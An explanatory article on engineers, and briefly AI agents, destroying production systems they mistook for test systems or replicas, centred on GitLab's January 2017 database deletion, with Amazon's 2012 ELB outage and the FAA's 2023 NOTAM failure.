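# Production systems destroyed because they were taken for test systems or replicas: cases among engineers and AI agents

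## Production, test systems and replicas: how a command finds its target

Organisations that run software usually run several copies of it. Customers use one of these, the live system. Engineers use others to test changes, and some are kept ready to take over if the main machine fails. The same people work on all of them, often within the same hour and with the same tools, and sometimes someone deletes or overwrites the live system, thinking it is a test system or a replica. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, wiped the primary database instead of its replica. Since 2025 AI agents, programs in which a language model runs commands itself, have made similar errors.

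Most of the commands in such incidents are ordinary. An engineer may wipe a test database several times a day, and the same command would also wipe the live database. Often nothing in the command itself determines which database it wipes.

### Why organisations keep near-identical copies

Production is the live system that customers and other users depend on. Because a faulty change there hurts them at once, engineers try changes elsewhere first. A development environment is a programmer's own copy, often on a laptop. A test environment runs automatic checks on new code. Staging is a rehearsal copy, where a team installs a new version before customers get it, or runs a migration (a scripted change to a database's structure) to see whether it works. Engineers routinely empty and rebuild these copies, so a habit of deleting things there without much thought should do no harm.

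Testing in staging is of little use unless staging resembles production. The Twelve-Factor App's *Dev/prod parity*, part of a set of rules for building software that runs as a service, asks developers to keep development, staging and production as similar as possible, including the type and version of database, because small differences cause code that passed its tests in staging to fail in production. A fault that appears only in production is very expensive to find at release, according to O'Reilly's *dev/prod parity*, a passage from a handbook for operations engineers.

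Test environments rarely match production exactly. In many organisations, according to O'Reilly's *Environment Parity*, the environments differ in scale, database drivers, firewalls and security rules, and some staff can install software in one environment but not in another. These differences in permissions can stop a command that an engineer sends to the wrong environment. A team that copies production exactly, including its access rules, may therefore prevent some bugs but also remove this protection.

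Production can also contain copies of a database. The primary is the server that takes all changes, and a replica is a server that continuously copies it. Aiven's *Terminology for PostgreSQL* treats "replica" and "standby" as synonyms, and "secondary" means the same thing. PostgreSQL's *Log-Shipping Standby Servers* explains how this widely used database program does the copying. The primary writes every change to a log and streams the log to the replica, which replays it, typically less than a second behind. If the primary fails, an administrator promotes the replica, which then becomes the primary. Until then, the replica can answer queries that only read data. Because the log also includes table deletions, a replica protects against a broken machine far better than against a wrong command.

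The PostgreSQL manual likewise advises administrators to make the primary and the replica as similar as possible, and any extra storage locations must have the same path on both. A server starts up as a replica if its data directory contains a file named `standby.signal`. If a replica falls so far behind that the primary has already discarded the part of the log it needs, the administrator has to rebuild it from a fresh copy of the primary, which in practice begins with emptying the replica's data directory. The command that does this is maintenance on a replica, but on the primary, where the path is usually the same, it is a destructive action, one that deletes or overwrites data or infrastructure and that nobody can simply undo.

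### Five things that fix a target

The target of a command is the server, database or account that it will act on. An operator can often name the target explicitly, but most tools also accept a command that doesn't. Five things can then determine the target: the machine that the terminal session runs on, a configuration file or environment variable, the tool's default, the credential, and the identifier of the resource. The operator can always see the identifier when pressing Enter, because it is part of the command, and can see the machine's name if the terminal's prompt includes it. The other three are normally not visible.

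**The machine.** When an engineer opens a terminal session on a remote server, commands typed in that window act on that server. For example, `rm -rf /var/lib/postgresql/data` deletes a database's files on whichever machine the session is connected to. The prompt, the short text that the terminal prints before each command, may show which machine that is. In Bash, the standard command interpreter on most Linux systems, the machine's name is one of more than two dozen optional elements listed in GNU's *Controlling the Prompt*. By default, Bash shows only its own version number, according to Safari Books Online's *Customizing Your Prompt*, though some operating systems replace that with the user's name and the machine's. Even when the prompt includes the machine's name, the short form stops at the first full stop, so `db1.staging` and `db1.production` both appear as `db1`.

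**Configuration.** The command `kubectl delete namespace shop` removes a group of running programs from a cluster, a set of machines that the Kubernetes software manages together, but it does not include the cluster's name. kubectl finds the cluster through its configuration, following the rules in Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files*. It uses the configuration file that the operator names with a flag. Without a flag, it uses the file or files listed in `KUBECONFIG`, an environment variable (a named value that a session passes to the programs it starts). If there are several files, kubectl merges them, and the first file to set a value takes precedence. If the variable does not exist, kubectl reads a file in the user's home directory. A context is a saved choice of cluster, namespace and user, and kubectl uses the configuration's "current context" unless the operator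 gives another on the command line.

That choice is saved in a file, so it persists after the session ends. An engineer who switched to production on Friday to look something up is still on production on Monday, and so is any other terminal window that reads the same file.

Applications find their databases in much the same way. On Heroku, a hosting service, each application's configuration contains the address of its database as a URL. Heroku's *Development and Configuration Principles* lists as an advantage that a developer can swap the database without changing the code. The Twelve-Factor App has the rule "Store config in the environment". The rule follows from the wish to keep environments alike, since identical code can run everywhere only if whatever differs is kept outside it. One line in a file that nobody has open can then determine whether a test run is harmless or destroys production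 data.

A **default target** is the system a tool acts on when the operator names none. For example, typing `psql` alone opens a session on a database. According to Crunchy Data's *Database Connection Control Functions*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, when a connection setting is left blank, PostgreSQL's client software uses an environment variable if one is set and a built-in value otherwise. PostgreSQL's own reference pages list the built-in values as the server on the same machine, the operator's account name as the user, and the user's name as the database. These are about the safest defaults possible on a laptop, but on a production server they connect the operator to production.

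The psql prompt gives limited help in telling servers apart. Paquier, a PostgreSQL developer, notes that by default it shows the name of the database but not the server. Near-identical copies often contain databases of the same name. In *Adding the host name to the PgSQL shell*, Kelly (2009), who had one development and one production server, told the PostgreSQL mailing list about "always double-checking" which of them was on the other end, and asked how to put the server's name in the prompt. One setting does this, but for a connection to the same machine it shows `[local]`, whichever server that is.

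Naming the server does not always determine the target either. If PostgreSQL's client has both a host name and a numeric address, it connects to the address and mostly ignores the name. Given a list of servers, it tries each in turn until one answers, so the target can depend on which machines are running.

A credential is a password, key or token that lets a person or program into a system. Many online services use one address for every account and identify the account only by its key. Suppose a script instructs a payment company to delete all customer records. The same instruction, sent to the same address, deletes the live account's records with the live key and the test account's records with the test key. Tools usually read the key from a file or an environment variable, so the operator does not see it.

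Credentials can also act as a barrier, since a server refuses a command sent with the wrong ones. Convenient tools tend to remove this barrier. A Kubernetes context, for example, pairs a cluster with the user's credentials for it, so an engineer who switches to the wrong cluster also switches to credentials that work on that cluster.

Some commands find their target by its identifier. `delete-volume vol-0b7e41c9` deletes the disk with that identifier, wherever it is and whatever depends on it. The operator may be unable to tell from the identifier whether the disk belongs to staging or production, because cloud providers generate these strings automatically. A name that a person chose, such as `orders-staging`, is better if it is still accurate.

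### Wrong-environment errors, slips and mistakes

A wrong-environment error occurs when an operator mistakes one system for another and takes an action there that would have suited the other. The term covers mistaking a primary for a replica as well as production for staging. It does not cover a command that reaches the intended system but removes too much there, as happened in Amazon's S3 storage outage of February 2017. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) reports that a team member entered one input incorrectly and removed more servers than intended. Amazon afterwards limited how much one command may remove. Such a limit protects less well against wiping the wrong database, because the job may call for wiping one.

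Psychologists classify operators' errors as slips, lapses or mistakes. Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and left out errors in choosing goals or making decisions, which belong with what James Reason calls mistakes. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason first asks whether the person intended to act, since he does not count an involuntary action as an error. He then asks whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If they did and the result was still wrong, the plan was at fault and the error is a mistake. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who adjusts the dose with the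 wrong formula has made a mistake.

Norman's "mode error" is the closest to acting in the wrong environment. The name comes from text editors that had one mode for typing text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who typed "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage. In such a case the person has a sound intention and carries it out properly but misreads the situation. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2007) give the example of deleting a file while in the wrong directory, and doing so on the wrong server would be a wrong-environment error.

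Norman classifies mode errors as slips, which is right for some of the cases. An engineer with two windows open who types into the wrong one has a good plan and would see the problem as soon as someone pointed at the screen. But an engineer who found last week that the configuration pointed to the test database may not know that a colleague has since changed it. This engineer types the command as planned, but the plan includes a false belief, so by Reason's test the error is a mistake. Asking "is this production?" may help the engineer with two windows, but the one with the outdated belief will answer "no". Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, describes mistakes as "much harder to detect" than slips.

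Both are harder to catch when systems are alike. According to Norman, people notice a slip when they can compare what they expected with what happened and the two differ. On a near-identical copy, the result may match what they expected, because the same tables appear, the same command succeeds, and the terminal prints the same reply. Reason lists expectation and similarity of appearance, location and function among the causes of misidentification. He notes that train drivers occasionally mistake a red signal for green because they have always seen a green one at that spot. An engineer who has emptied the staging database forty times has a similar expectation. Reason concludes that human cognition is hard to change and that working conditions are easier to change.

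### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and calling other software. The model receives text, such as a user's request, standing instructions and file contents, and produces text that may include a command. A program around the model runs the command on a real machine and adds the output to the text the model receives, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

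The model's only information about its surroundings is therefore what people have written for it and what its tools have returned. It does not see the red background that some engineers give their production windows, or hear a colleague ask what it is doing. If an agent uses psql to delete a table, the reply is `DROP TABLE`, whichever server sent it. An agent can check the machine's name with `hostname` and the active context with `kubectl config current-context`, but the results enter the model's input only if the agent runs these commands. The same five things determine its target whether or not it checks. An agent that an engineer starts on a laptop can commonly use that laptop's configuration files and environment variables, including credentials for systems unrelated to its task.

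## GitLab, January 2017: the primary database wiped in place of the replica

In January 2017 GitLab's hosting site, GitLab.com, kept all its database records on one PostgreSQL primary, `db1.cluster.gitlab.com`. One replica, `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`, was there to take over if the primary failed. On the evening of 31 January an engineer trying to repair the replica deleted the primary's data.

GitLab opened its working notes to the public and streamed the recovery on YouTube, where about 5,000 people watched at the peak. GitLab (2017) published a summary on 1 February and a much fuller account, *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), on 10 February. The two agree on the order of events but differ by about an hour on some of the times. GitLab's engineers wiped a database directory twice that evening, first on the correct server and then on the wrong one. Some retellings get this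 central point wrong. The introduction to an interview in Increment, a magazine for software engineers, for example, describes a single deletion.

### The evening of 31 January

GitLab's posts call the engineer "team-member-1". He is Yorick Peterse, who has since written about the evening under his own name. That day he was working on staging, where he wanted to try pgpool-II, which spreads queries over several database servers. At about 17:20 UTC he took an LVM snapshot (a copy of a disk's contents at one moment) of the production database and loaded it into staging. An automatic job did the same every night at 01:00, but he wanted fresher data for his tests.

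At about 19:00 the load on the production database rose, and many users could no longer post comments. GitLab suspected spammers, who were creating large numbers of snippets (short pieces of shared text). Staff blocked internet addresses and removed accounts, including one used from 47,000 addresses. They later found that some of the load came from a background job that was deleting everything belonging to a GitLab employee's account. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and somebody had accidentally scheduled the account for removal.

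Under this load the replica fell behind, and it was about 4 GB behind when the engineers began to work on it. The primary had already discarded parts of its log that the replica still needed, and GitLab kept no archive of the log, so the engineers had to rebuild `db2` with `pg_basebackup`, PostgreSQL's tool for copying a whole database from another server. One of them first wiped `/var/opt/gitlab/postgresql/data` on `db2`, which was the right command on the right machine.

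`pg_basebackup` hung instead of starting the copy, and gave no useful output even though the engineers had asked for detailed messages. It reported only after a few tries that `db1` had no free connections for replication. The `max_wal_senders` setting on `db1` limited these connections to three. Peterse raised it to 32 and restarted PostgreSQL on `db1`, which then failed to start because it was requesting too many semaphores, which the operating system limits. He cut `max_connections` from 8,000 to 2,000, and the database started. The value of 8,000 had worked for almost a year. According to GitLab's live notes, saved in *Database Incident* (zph, 2017), its sudden failure caused much of the evening's frustration.

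`pg_basebackup` could now connect, but it still printed nothing. One engineer ran it under `strace`, which lists a program's requests to the operating system, and learned only that it was waiting for something. Peterse had told colleagues that he was about to stop for the night, at around 23:00 his time, but had stayed because of the replication trouble.

The engineer decided that the data directory on `db2`, the replica, must be in the way and ran a command to delete it again. A second or two later he noticed that he was on `db1`, the primary. He stopped the command at 23:27 UTC, when about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained.

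### Why the copying tool's silence looked like a fault

`pg_basebackup` was working normally. Simon Riggs, a PostgreSQL developer and the technical head of the database consultancy 2ndQuadrant, explains the wait in *Dataloss at GitLab*. The tool first makes the primary carry out a checkpoint, which writes the changes held in memory to disk. PostgreSQL deliberately spreads this work out to avoid slowing the disks for everyone else. With default settings it takes about four minutes, and the tool prints nothing in the meantime. GitLab's first post gives the wait as up to ten minutes, citing another of its engineers.

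Nobody working on the problem that evening knew this. GitLab's runbooks, its written instructions for operators, did not clearly describe the wait, and according to the postmortem neither did PostgreSQL's manual. The engineers had also just seen the same tool hang because of a real fault, a shortage of connections, so when it went quiet again after they had fixed that, another fault was a reasonable guess. `strace` could not show whether there was one, because a stuck program and a waiting one can look the same from outside.

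Peterse's guess about the cause was plausible too. `pg_basebackup` needs an empty directory to copy into. It normally prints an error if it finds files there, but after an evening of odd behaviour he was not sure that it would. According to the postmortem, he suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind. According to the first post, he suspected instead that the directory's existence was the problem, even though it was empty.

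Readers of Riggs's article disagreed about how much blame the tool deserves. One argued that it had behaved as it always does, that the operator was in a hurry to get home, and that nobody should run an unfamiliar command for the first time on production late at night. Another had also seen the tool print nothing and called this a usability problem, since people who conclude that it has failed may go on to lose data. GitLab's posts better support the second reader. The operator ran the second deletion only because they believed the tool was stuck, and one printed line about a checkpoint would have corrected that belief. However, the lack of output does not explain why the deletion ran on `db1`.

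Riggs, responding to the first post, doubted that GitLab needed to rebuild the replica, since a lag of 4 GB is sometimes normal. According to the later postmortem, `db1` had already discarded log segments that `db2` needed, in which case `db2` could not have caught up without a rebuild.

### Why the same command was now wrong

Peterse made two errors, and only the second did damage. He first misdiagnosed the problem. Clearing the directory on `db2` again would not have helped, because nothing was wrong there, so in Reason's terms the plan was a mistake. It would have been harmless, though, because the directory was empty or nearly so, and at worst he would have had to restart the copy. He then cleared the directory on the primary instead of `db2`, which fits Norman's description of a mode error.

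The command did not show the engineer which server he was on, because the path was the same on both. Earlier that evening, it had removed an outdated copy on `db2` that GitLab was about to replace. On `db1` it removed the only up-to-date copy. Until `db2` was wiped, GitLab could have switched over to it and lost only the most recent changes.

Neither of GitLab's posts explains how Peterse typed the command on `db1`, but he may have confused the two servers because the repair involved both. He had to change settings and restart the database on `db1`, then do the wiping and copying on `db2`, so he would have had sessions open on both servers or kept switching between them.

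His prompt showed the name of the server he was on. *Update PS1 across all hosts to more clearly differentiate between hosts*, a task GitLab opened afterwards, reproduces it as `yorickpeterse@db1:~$`, with the user and machine in green and the path in blue. (PS1 is the setting that controls the prompt in Bash.) The prompt had the same colours on every machine and used the short host name, so on `db2` it would have differed by one character. Staging, where he had spent the day, also had a `db1`, and his prompt there would have looked the same.

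The posts also don't explain how the engineer noticed his mistake. He expected the directory to be empty or nearly so, in which case deleting it would have been almost instant. A colleague's remark in the live notes gives the command as `rm -Rvf`, and the `v` makes it print the name of each file it deletes. If that is right, a stream of file names may have alerted him. He noticed too late because deleting even a very large file is quick, since the operating system mostly just removes its record of where the file is. Sid Sijbrandij, then GitLab's chief executive, asked in the notes whether the team could undelete the files and was told that they could not.

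Peterse immediately reported in the company's chat rooms that he had made a big mistake. Sijbrandij told Increment that this was several minutes before the monitoring alarms went off. Peterse was not the engineer on call. According to Sijbrandij, the engineers were not following a runbook, because the trouble with the replica did not yet count as an outage.

### The recovery routes and why they failed

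GitLab concluded in its first post that each of the five ways it counted of recovering lost data either did not work reliably or had never been set up.

The replica was the quickest route, and the engineers had already emptied it.

The engineers next checked the daily backup. Every 24 hours, a scheduled job was supposed to export the database to a file with PostgreSQL's `pg_dump` program and upload the file to Amazon's S3 storage, but the storage area was empty. The job had failed because it used `pg_dump` 9.2 on a PostgreSQL 9.6 database, and `pg_dump` stops with an error when the database is a newer major version. GitLab's installation package contained both versions and chose between them by reading a version file in the database's data directory, defaulting to 9.2 if there was no such file. The backup job ran on an application server, which had no database and therefore no data directory,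 so the package chose 9.2 every time.

The backup job sent an email when it failed, but the receiving server rejected these messages. GitLab.com used DMARC, a standard that lets mail servers reject messages they can't verify as coming from the domain they name, and nobody had set up the emails from scheduled jobs to meet it. To staff, a backup that failed every night looked the same as one that succeeded. According to the postmortem, nobody tested restoring from the backups because nobody was responsible for the procedure.

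Other organisations have also missed failure alerts. In Brent Ozar Unlimited's *SQL Server DBA's Guide to the Gitlab Outage*, a database consultant recalls telling a large corporation that its databases were corrupt. The head of its database team replied that the consultant's script must be wrong, because the team ran corruption checks on every server and never received failure emails. The checks had been failing for years, but the emails were going to a defunct mailing list, and the company permanently lost data.

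GitLab also used disk snapshots from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where its servers ran, but only for the servers that stored code repositories. It had assumed that its other backups were enough for the databases. A snapshot might have been slow to restore in any case, since GitLab had once needed more than a week to restore one.

That left the LVM snapshots, which GitLab took only to fill staging with realistic data. The nightly one was almost 24 hours old. The one Peterse had made for his tests was about six hours old, and GitLab restored production from it. In *What it was like working for GitLab*, a memoir he wrote years later, Peterse calls the evening the lowest and scariest moment of his career and says he does not know what would have happened without that snapshot.

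Copying the data from staging to production took about 18 hours, because GitLab ran staging on cheap disks to save money and Azure limited them to around 60 megabits per second. The staging copy also had no webhooks, which are addresses that customers register so that GitLab can contact their systems when something happens in a project. GitLab deleted the webhooks whenever it loaded production data into staging, so that tests could not set off events in customers' systems. To recover them, the engineers built a second database from the original snapshot, left out the deletion step, and copied the webhooks across from there. They also moved every record counter forward by 100,000 so that new records could not receive numbers that GitLab had already given to lost ones.

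The database was back at about 17:00 UTC on 1 February and the webhooks about an hour later. GitLab puts the outage at about 18 hours, while Peterse remembers the recovery taking around 24. Everything written to the database between 17:20 and about 23:30 was lost. GitLab estimated the loss at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored repositories separately, and customers who ran GitLab's software on their own servers were unaffected. GitLab later used the surviving repositories to recreate entries for the lost projects, without their issues and other records.

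### What GitLab changed

The postmortem lists 15 tasks, most of them about recovery. These include hourly LVM snapshots, Azure snapshots of the database disks, monitoring of backups, automated tests that check backups by restoring them, better instructions for rebuilding a replica, and an owner for "data durability", responsible for making sure that data survives. One task, the new prompt, was meant to help engineers see which machine they were on.

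GitLab decided not to restrict which commands its production engineers could run. The live notes had included a suggestion to block `rm -rf` on the database directory, with doubts about whether this was feasible, or necessary once proper backups existed. According to the postmortem, a safer version of `rm` would protect against one accidental command but not against disk corruption or the many other ways of losing data. GitLab preferred an environment where people can make mistakes and recover quickly, with recovery procedures they use often enough to know that they work.

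This is a convincing argument for working on backups first, because hourly snapshots reduce the worst loss from a day to about an hour, whatever destroyed the data. But a backup does not keep the site running while engineers restore it, and the argument does not address Riggs's more modest proposal that engineers rebuild replicas with a script that first checks whether the machine is a standby. The check would block deletion on a primary but not on a replica. A script could easily have distinguished the two machines that night, because PostgreSQL was running as the primary on `db1` and not running at all on `db2`. Riggs recommended repmgr, a free replication management tool that his company maintained.

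GitLab tracked the follow-up work in *Listing all issues related to Jan 31st outage to track their progress*, where it ticked off the prompt, the hourly snapshots and the owner for data durability. *Hourly LVM snapshots of the production databases* described daily snapshots as inadequate for recovery and called for keeping hourly ones for at least 24 hours. The engineers also began streaming the database's log continuously to cloud storage using a tool called WAL-E. They did not tick off the automated restore tests, which they had replaced with a new task to automate restores with WAL-E. Monitoring for the WAL-E backups was still missing when they last updated the list.

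GitLab's current backup policy covers both gaps. It commits the company to a full database backup every hour, continuous archiving of the log, regular test restores and alerts when a backup is missing. In 2017 the warning depended on the failing job sending a message, so a fault in the mail system was enough to hide it. An alert for a missing backup doesn't need the job to send anything. GitLab now allows at most eight hours for a full recovery after a disaster.

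In March 2017 GitLab (2017) announced that it was promoting Peterse to senior developer. He had qualified shortly before the incident, and the outage did not change the company's decision. GitLab also argued that nobody would be open about mistakes if they feared the consequences. Peterse had put his own name in the public notes, but GitLab decided to remove names from such documents in future, in case other engineers did not want to be named.

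### What became of the prompt

The prompt task was to use bold red on production machines and ordinary yellow on staging, and to show more of the host name, such as `db1.cluster` or `db1.staging`. This would help an engineer who takes production for staging, but Peterse had confused two production servers. Under the proposal, both would have had red prompts, and their longer names, `db1.cluster` and `db2.cluster`, would still have differed by only one character. A red prompt might have made him more careful in general, but he already believed he was on a production machine and had good reason to be deleting files on one that evening.

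GitLab marked the prompt change as done in its tracker without recording there which format it had chosen. The company's later host names include the environment. GitLab's report on a one-minute outage lists the primary as `patroni-04-db-gprd.c.gitlab-production.internal` and one replica as `patroni-02-db-gprd.c.gitlab-production.internal`, where `gprd` stands for production. Neither name gives the server's role, and a permanent name can hardly do so, because the roles change. Patroni, the software that now manages GitLab's database servers, promotes a replica when the primary fails, so the label "replica" could be wrong a minute later. To show the role reliably, a prompt would have to query the database each time.

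GitLab has since put similar information in other places, including the Rails console, where its engineers and customers often type commands directly into the running application. GitLab's *Output some useful information when running the rails console* is a change that prints details of the server whenever someone opens a console, to help administrators who have several open. Where an organisation runs copies of GitLab at more than one site, the message includes whether the server belongs to the primary site or a secondary one. For its own staff, GitLab's *Connecting To a Rails Console via Teleport* sets different rules for each environment. Anyone with the standard read-only role can open a console on staging without asking, while production takes an additional step, which gives engineers a reason to know that they are in production.

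Other companies copied the red prompt. TrackJS, which sells a tool for tracking errors on websites, describes in *learning from gitlab making production obvious* how it reviewed its practices after the outage. It reasoned that people with many terminal windows open easily forget which is which, so it used its configuration software to mark the production machines.

Some experienced administrators doubt that such signals work in a crisis. Voice of the DBA's *Problems With Database Problems* (2017), a database administrator's blog post, discussed GitLab's outage two weeks later. Its author had tried coloured connections, separate accounts for production, and checking the connection before running a command. In the version that SQLServerCentral published, he concludes that "in the heat of the moment, nothing really works". He recommends having a partner check each command before anyone runs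 it, and warns against letting one person respond to a production crisis alone. This is one man's experience, but it matches GitLab's case, where Peterse's prompt already contained the information he needed and he did not use it late in a bad evening.

### How GitLab rebuilds a replica today

The procedure that went wrong in 2017 has changed more than the prompt has. For customers who run its software themselves, GitLab's *Troubleshooting PostgreSQL replication and failover for Linux package installations* now begins with a status table that shows which server is the leader (Patroni's word for the primary) and which replica has failed. The operator then runs one command, which shuts down the database on the broken replica, deletes its data directory and makes a fresh copy. The operator can name the replica in the command, so the target no longer has to depend on which window is active. If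 no name is given, the command acts on the server where it is run, so the manual recommends running it on the broken server in any case.

For its own site, GitLab sometimes replaces a broken replica instead of repairing it. Under its runbook *Handling Unhealthy Patroni Replica*, engineers take the replica out of service, destroy the whole machine, and let Terraform, a tool that creates servers from a written description, build a new one. Another runbook, *Adding a PostgreSQL replica*, still includes removing the old data directory by hand, but directs engineers to copy from another replica where they can. In 2017 GitLab had no second replica to copy from, so the repair had to involve the primary.

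GitLab's procedures still include running `rm -rf` on a PostgreSQL directory. A September 2025 plan for a scheduled change on its staging environment, *GSTG*, includes the command as a written step, which colleagues can read beforehand. The customer manual also keeps it as a fallback for when the automatic rebuild fails, with a warning to check that the server is the correct replica and not the leader. For a related repair, the manual suggests a safer method if the disk has room for a second copy. The operator can rename the directory and delete it only once the replica is working again. On the wrong server, this would still stop the database, but the data would survive and the operator could rename the directory back.

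## Amazon's load balancers in 2012 and the US flight notice system in 2023

Amazon and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) each had an outage that affected far more people than GitLab's, but they published less about it. On 24 December 2012 a developer at Amazon's cloud computing business deleted live data about the load balancers it ran for customers. In January 2023 contractors deleted files from the FAA's system for warning pilots of hazards, and the agency halted departures across the United States. Both organisations described the deletion as accidental but, unlike GitLab, neither explained which system the operator thought the command would reach. Classifying these outages as wrong-environment errors is therefore an inference, which is reasonable for Amazon but much weaker for the FAA.

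### What the load balancers' state data did

A load balancer distributes a website's incoming requests among the servers behind it. Amazon's Elastic Load Balancing service (ELB) runs load balancers for its customers. A separate set of programs, the control plane, creates them, changes their settings, and resizes them as traffic varies. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) explains that the control plane keeps "state data" on the configuration of every load balancer in a region, including which servers each one should send traffic to.

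Running load balancers could handle requests without this data, but the control plane needed it to change them correctly. The deletion therefore did little harm at first, and the damage grew as the control plane continued its normal work with incomplete records.

### Hours of partly failing requests

At 12:24 PM Pacific time on 24 December 2012, a maintenance process deleted part of the load balancer state data for Amazon's US-East region. The developer who ran it, one of very few with access to the production data, did not realise the mistake, so Amazon's engineers had to work from the symptoms alone. At GitLab, by contrast, the engineer noticed his mistake within a second or two and told his colleagues.

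The control plane became slow and returned errors to customers managing their load balancers. The engineers focused on these errors for the next couple of hours, puzzled that many requests still succeeded. Customers could create and manage new load balancers but could not manage existing ones. This pattern fits missing data, since a new load balancer would have a complete record while an older one might have lost its own. At the time, the problem may have looked more like a software fault than a deletion because the service still partly worked.

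Some customers' running load balancers then began to perform badly, but only after the control plane had tried to change them. It did this when a customer altered a setting or a load balancer needed to grow or shrink. The control plane lacked some of the state data it needed, so it configured them wrongly. The engineers discovered that the data was missing when they examined these load balancers closely.

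At 5:02 PM, more than four and a half hours after the deletion, the engineers switched off several of the control plane's automatic processes, including the one that resizes load balancers. This protected the load balancers that still worked, but it also prevented customers from changing them and stopped them from growing with traffic. At its peak, the fault affected 6.8% of the region's running load balancers.

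Netflix was among the customers affected. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IT Hiccups of the Week* (2013), its video streaming failed across Canada, Latin America and the United States at about 12:30 PM and did not fully recover until late on Christmas morning. That start time fits poorly with Amazon's statement that running load balancers worked normally at first, and may instead be when Amazon's own trouble began. Netflix had thought it had enough redundancy to survive such an incident.

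Amazon's engineers repaired some load balancers by hand that night while they tried to restore the state data to its condition just before 12:24 PM. The first method failed after several hours, but another succeeded at 2:45 AM on Christmas Day. The restored data was more than 14 hours out of date, so the engineers merged in everything that had changed since, and finished at about 5:40 AM. They turned the control plane's functions back on slowly to avoid harming the load balancers that still worked. Almost all the affected ones recovered by 10:30 AM, and Amazon told customers at 12:05 PM, nearly 24 hours after the deletion, that the service was operating normally.

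### What the developer may have believed

Amazon explained the cause in one sentence, writing that the maintenance process "was inadvertently run against the production ELB state data". The most natural reading is that the developer meant to run it on another copy, such as a test system, because the wording implies that the mistake was the target and not the process. If so, this was a wrong-environment error.

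The sentence would also fit a developer who knew the system was production but started the wrong process, or the right one with the wrong settings. That error would be closer to the one behind Amazon's 2017 S3 outage, when an engineer working on the intended system removed too much. Amazon had given these developers access to production for operational work, so working there was not itself an error.

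The developer's failure to notice does not settle the question either, since they might have believed that the data was a test copy or expected the process to be harmless on production. Amazon also does not explain whether the process found its target through a configuration file, a default, a credential or something else. Later summaries add nothing on these points. *Amazon ELB Service Event in the US-East Region*, an entry in a collection of software incidents, gives the cause in almost the same words as Amazon.

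### Access that should have needed approval each time

Amazon normally blocks all access to its services' production data. The ELB service had made an exception for a few developers because they still ran some operational processes that Amazon was automating. Amazon's rules required approval for each use of this access, but someone had made it permanent, so the developers could use it at any time without approval.

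Amazon corrected the setting, and developers now need approval through its change management procedure each time they access production. The company said this "would have prevented" the deletion, which is convincing if the developer confused two systems. A developer who thinks a process will run on a test copy does not ask for permission to change production, so the process would have been blocked even if the developer had no doubts.

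Amazon's claim that requiring approval would have prevented the mistake is weaker if the developer was knowingly working on production. Approval for that afternoon's work might also have allowed the wrong process to run, unless a reviewer had checked the exact command or the approval had covered only one operation. Amazon's confidence is therefore some evidence that the developer had no reason to be working on production at the time, but not strong evidence, because a company apologising to its customers has an interest in presenting its remedy as complete. Amazon Web Services adds that the same protection has prevented similar problems in its other services, but gives no examples or figures.

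Amazon had also revised its recovery procedure and expected to restore lost data much faster in future, whatever the cause of the loss. It believed it could reprogram the control plane to compare its central records with the actual state of the load balancers, so that the service could recover from data loss without a manual restore.

### The flight notice outage of January 2023

The FAA's notices, called NOTAMs (Notices to Air Missions), warn pilots about temporary conditions such as a closed runway, a faulty navigation aid or restricted airspace. *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen* (Nolen, 2023), the acting FAA administrator's testimony to the Senate, describes an older system, which ran on 30-year-old software and combined notices from every source, and a connected newer system that was gradually replacing it. Before the outage, the FAA had asked Congress for $29.4 million to replace what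 its budget request called "failing vintage hardware", the House Transportation Committee (2023) noted in a letter two days after the ground stop.

Nolen said the system became unreliable late on 10 January, while Senator Ted Cruz said it failed that afternoon, about 15 hours before the ground stop. The FAA opened a telephone hotline at 8 PM Eastern time. Its technical staff switched to one of three backup databases, but this did not solve the problem. Early on 11 January the system seemed to have recovered, but the notices still had formatting faults, and the FAA's air traffic managers ordered staff to rebuild the databases.

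Airlines had reported no effect on flights overnight. At about 7:15 AM, with the morning rush approaching and the work unfinished, Nolen stopped all departures in the United States. He testified that he lifted the order at 9:07 AM, but an FAA (2023) statement timed at 8:50 AM announced that the ground stop was over, and the agency had already let departures resume at Newark and Atlanta. The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *The Federal Aviation Administration's NOTAM System Failure and Its Impacts* (2024), lists more than 1,300 cancelled flights and more than 9,500 delayed flights. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, said it was the first national ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

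Cantwell asked why the FAA could not have used a backup. Nolen replied that when staff delete outdated notices, the system synchronises the deletion across the primary and its backups. An accidental deletion could evidently spread in the same way, as it can to a PostgreSQL replica. Cantwell concluded that the same deletion had affected the backup, and told Nolen that this was not true redundancy. The FAA had to recover the files from backup tapes.

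### What the FAA said about the cause

The FAA's explanation changed over nine days. On the evening of 11 January it blamed a damaged database file. The next day it said that unspecified "personnel" had damaged the file by failing to follow government procedures, Fortune (2023) reported. An unnamed person familiar with the FAA's review told Fortune that two people working for a contractor appeared to have introduced errors into the system's core data. On 19 January the FAA said contractors had "unintentionally deleted files" while trying to correct the synchronisation between the live primary database and a backup. It later identified the contractor as Spatial Front, of Bethesda, Maryland, which said it was cooperating with the investigation, according to The Washington Times (2023).

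These statements are compatible, since someone who breaks a procedure may delete files and damage a database. Brewer (2023), writing as the US government's chief records officer, says the National Archives had asked the FAA whether the deletion was an unauthorised disposal of government records. The Archives closed the case in February after the FAA reported that a database administrator had deleted the files during maintenance and that nothing was permanently lost. The FAA's published statements do not identify the files, the machine that held them, or what the administrator had meant to delete.

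The work resembled the repair at GitLab, and if the FAA's administrator meant to clear files from the backup but cleared them from the primary, the error was the same too. The only evidence for this mistake is that the tasks were similar.

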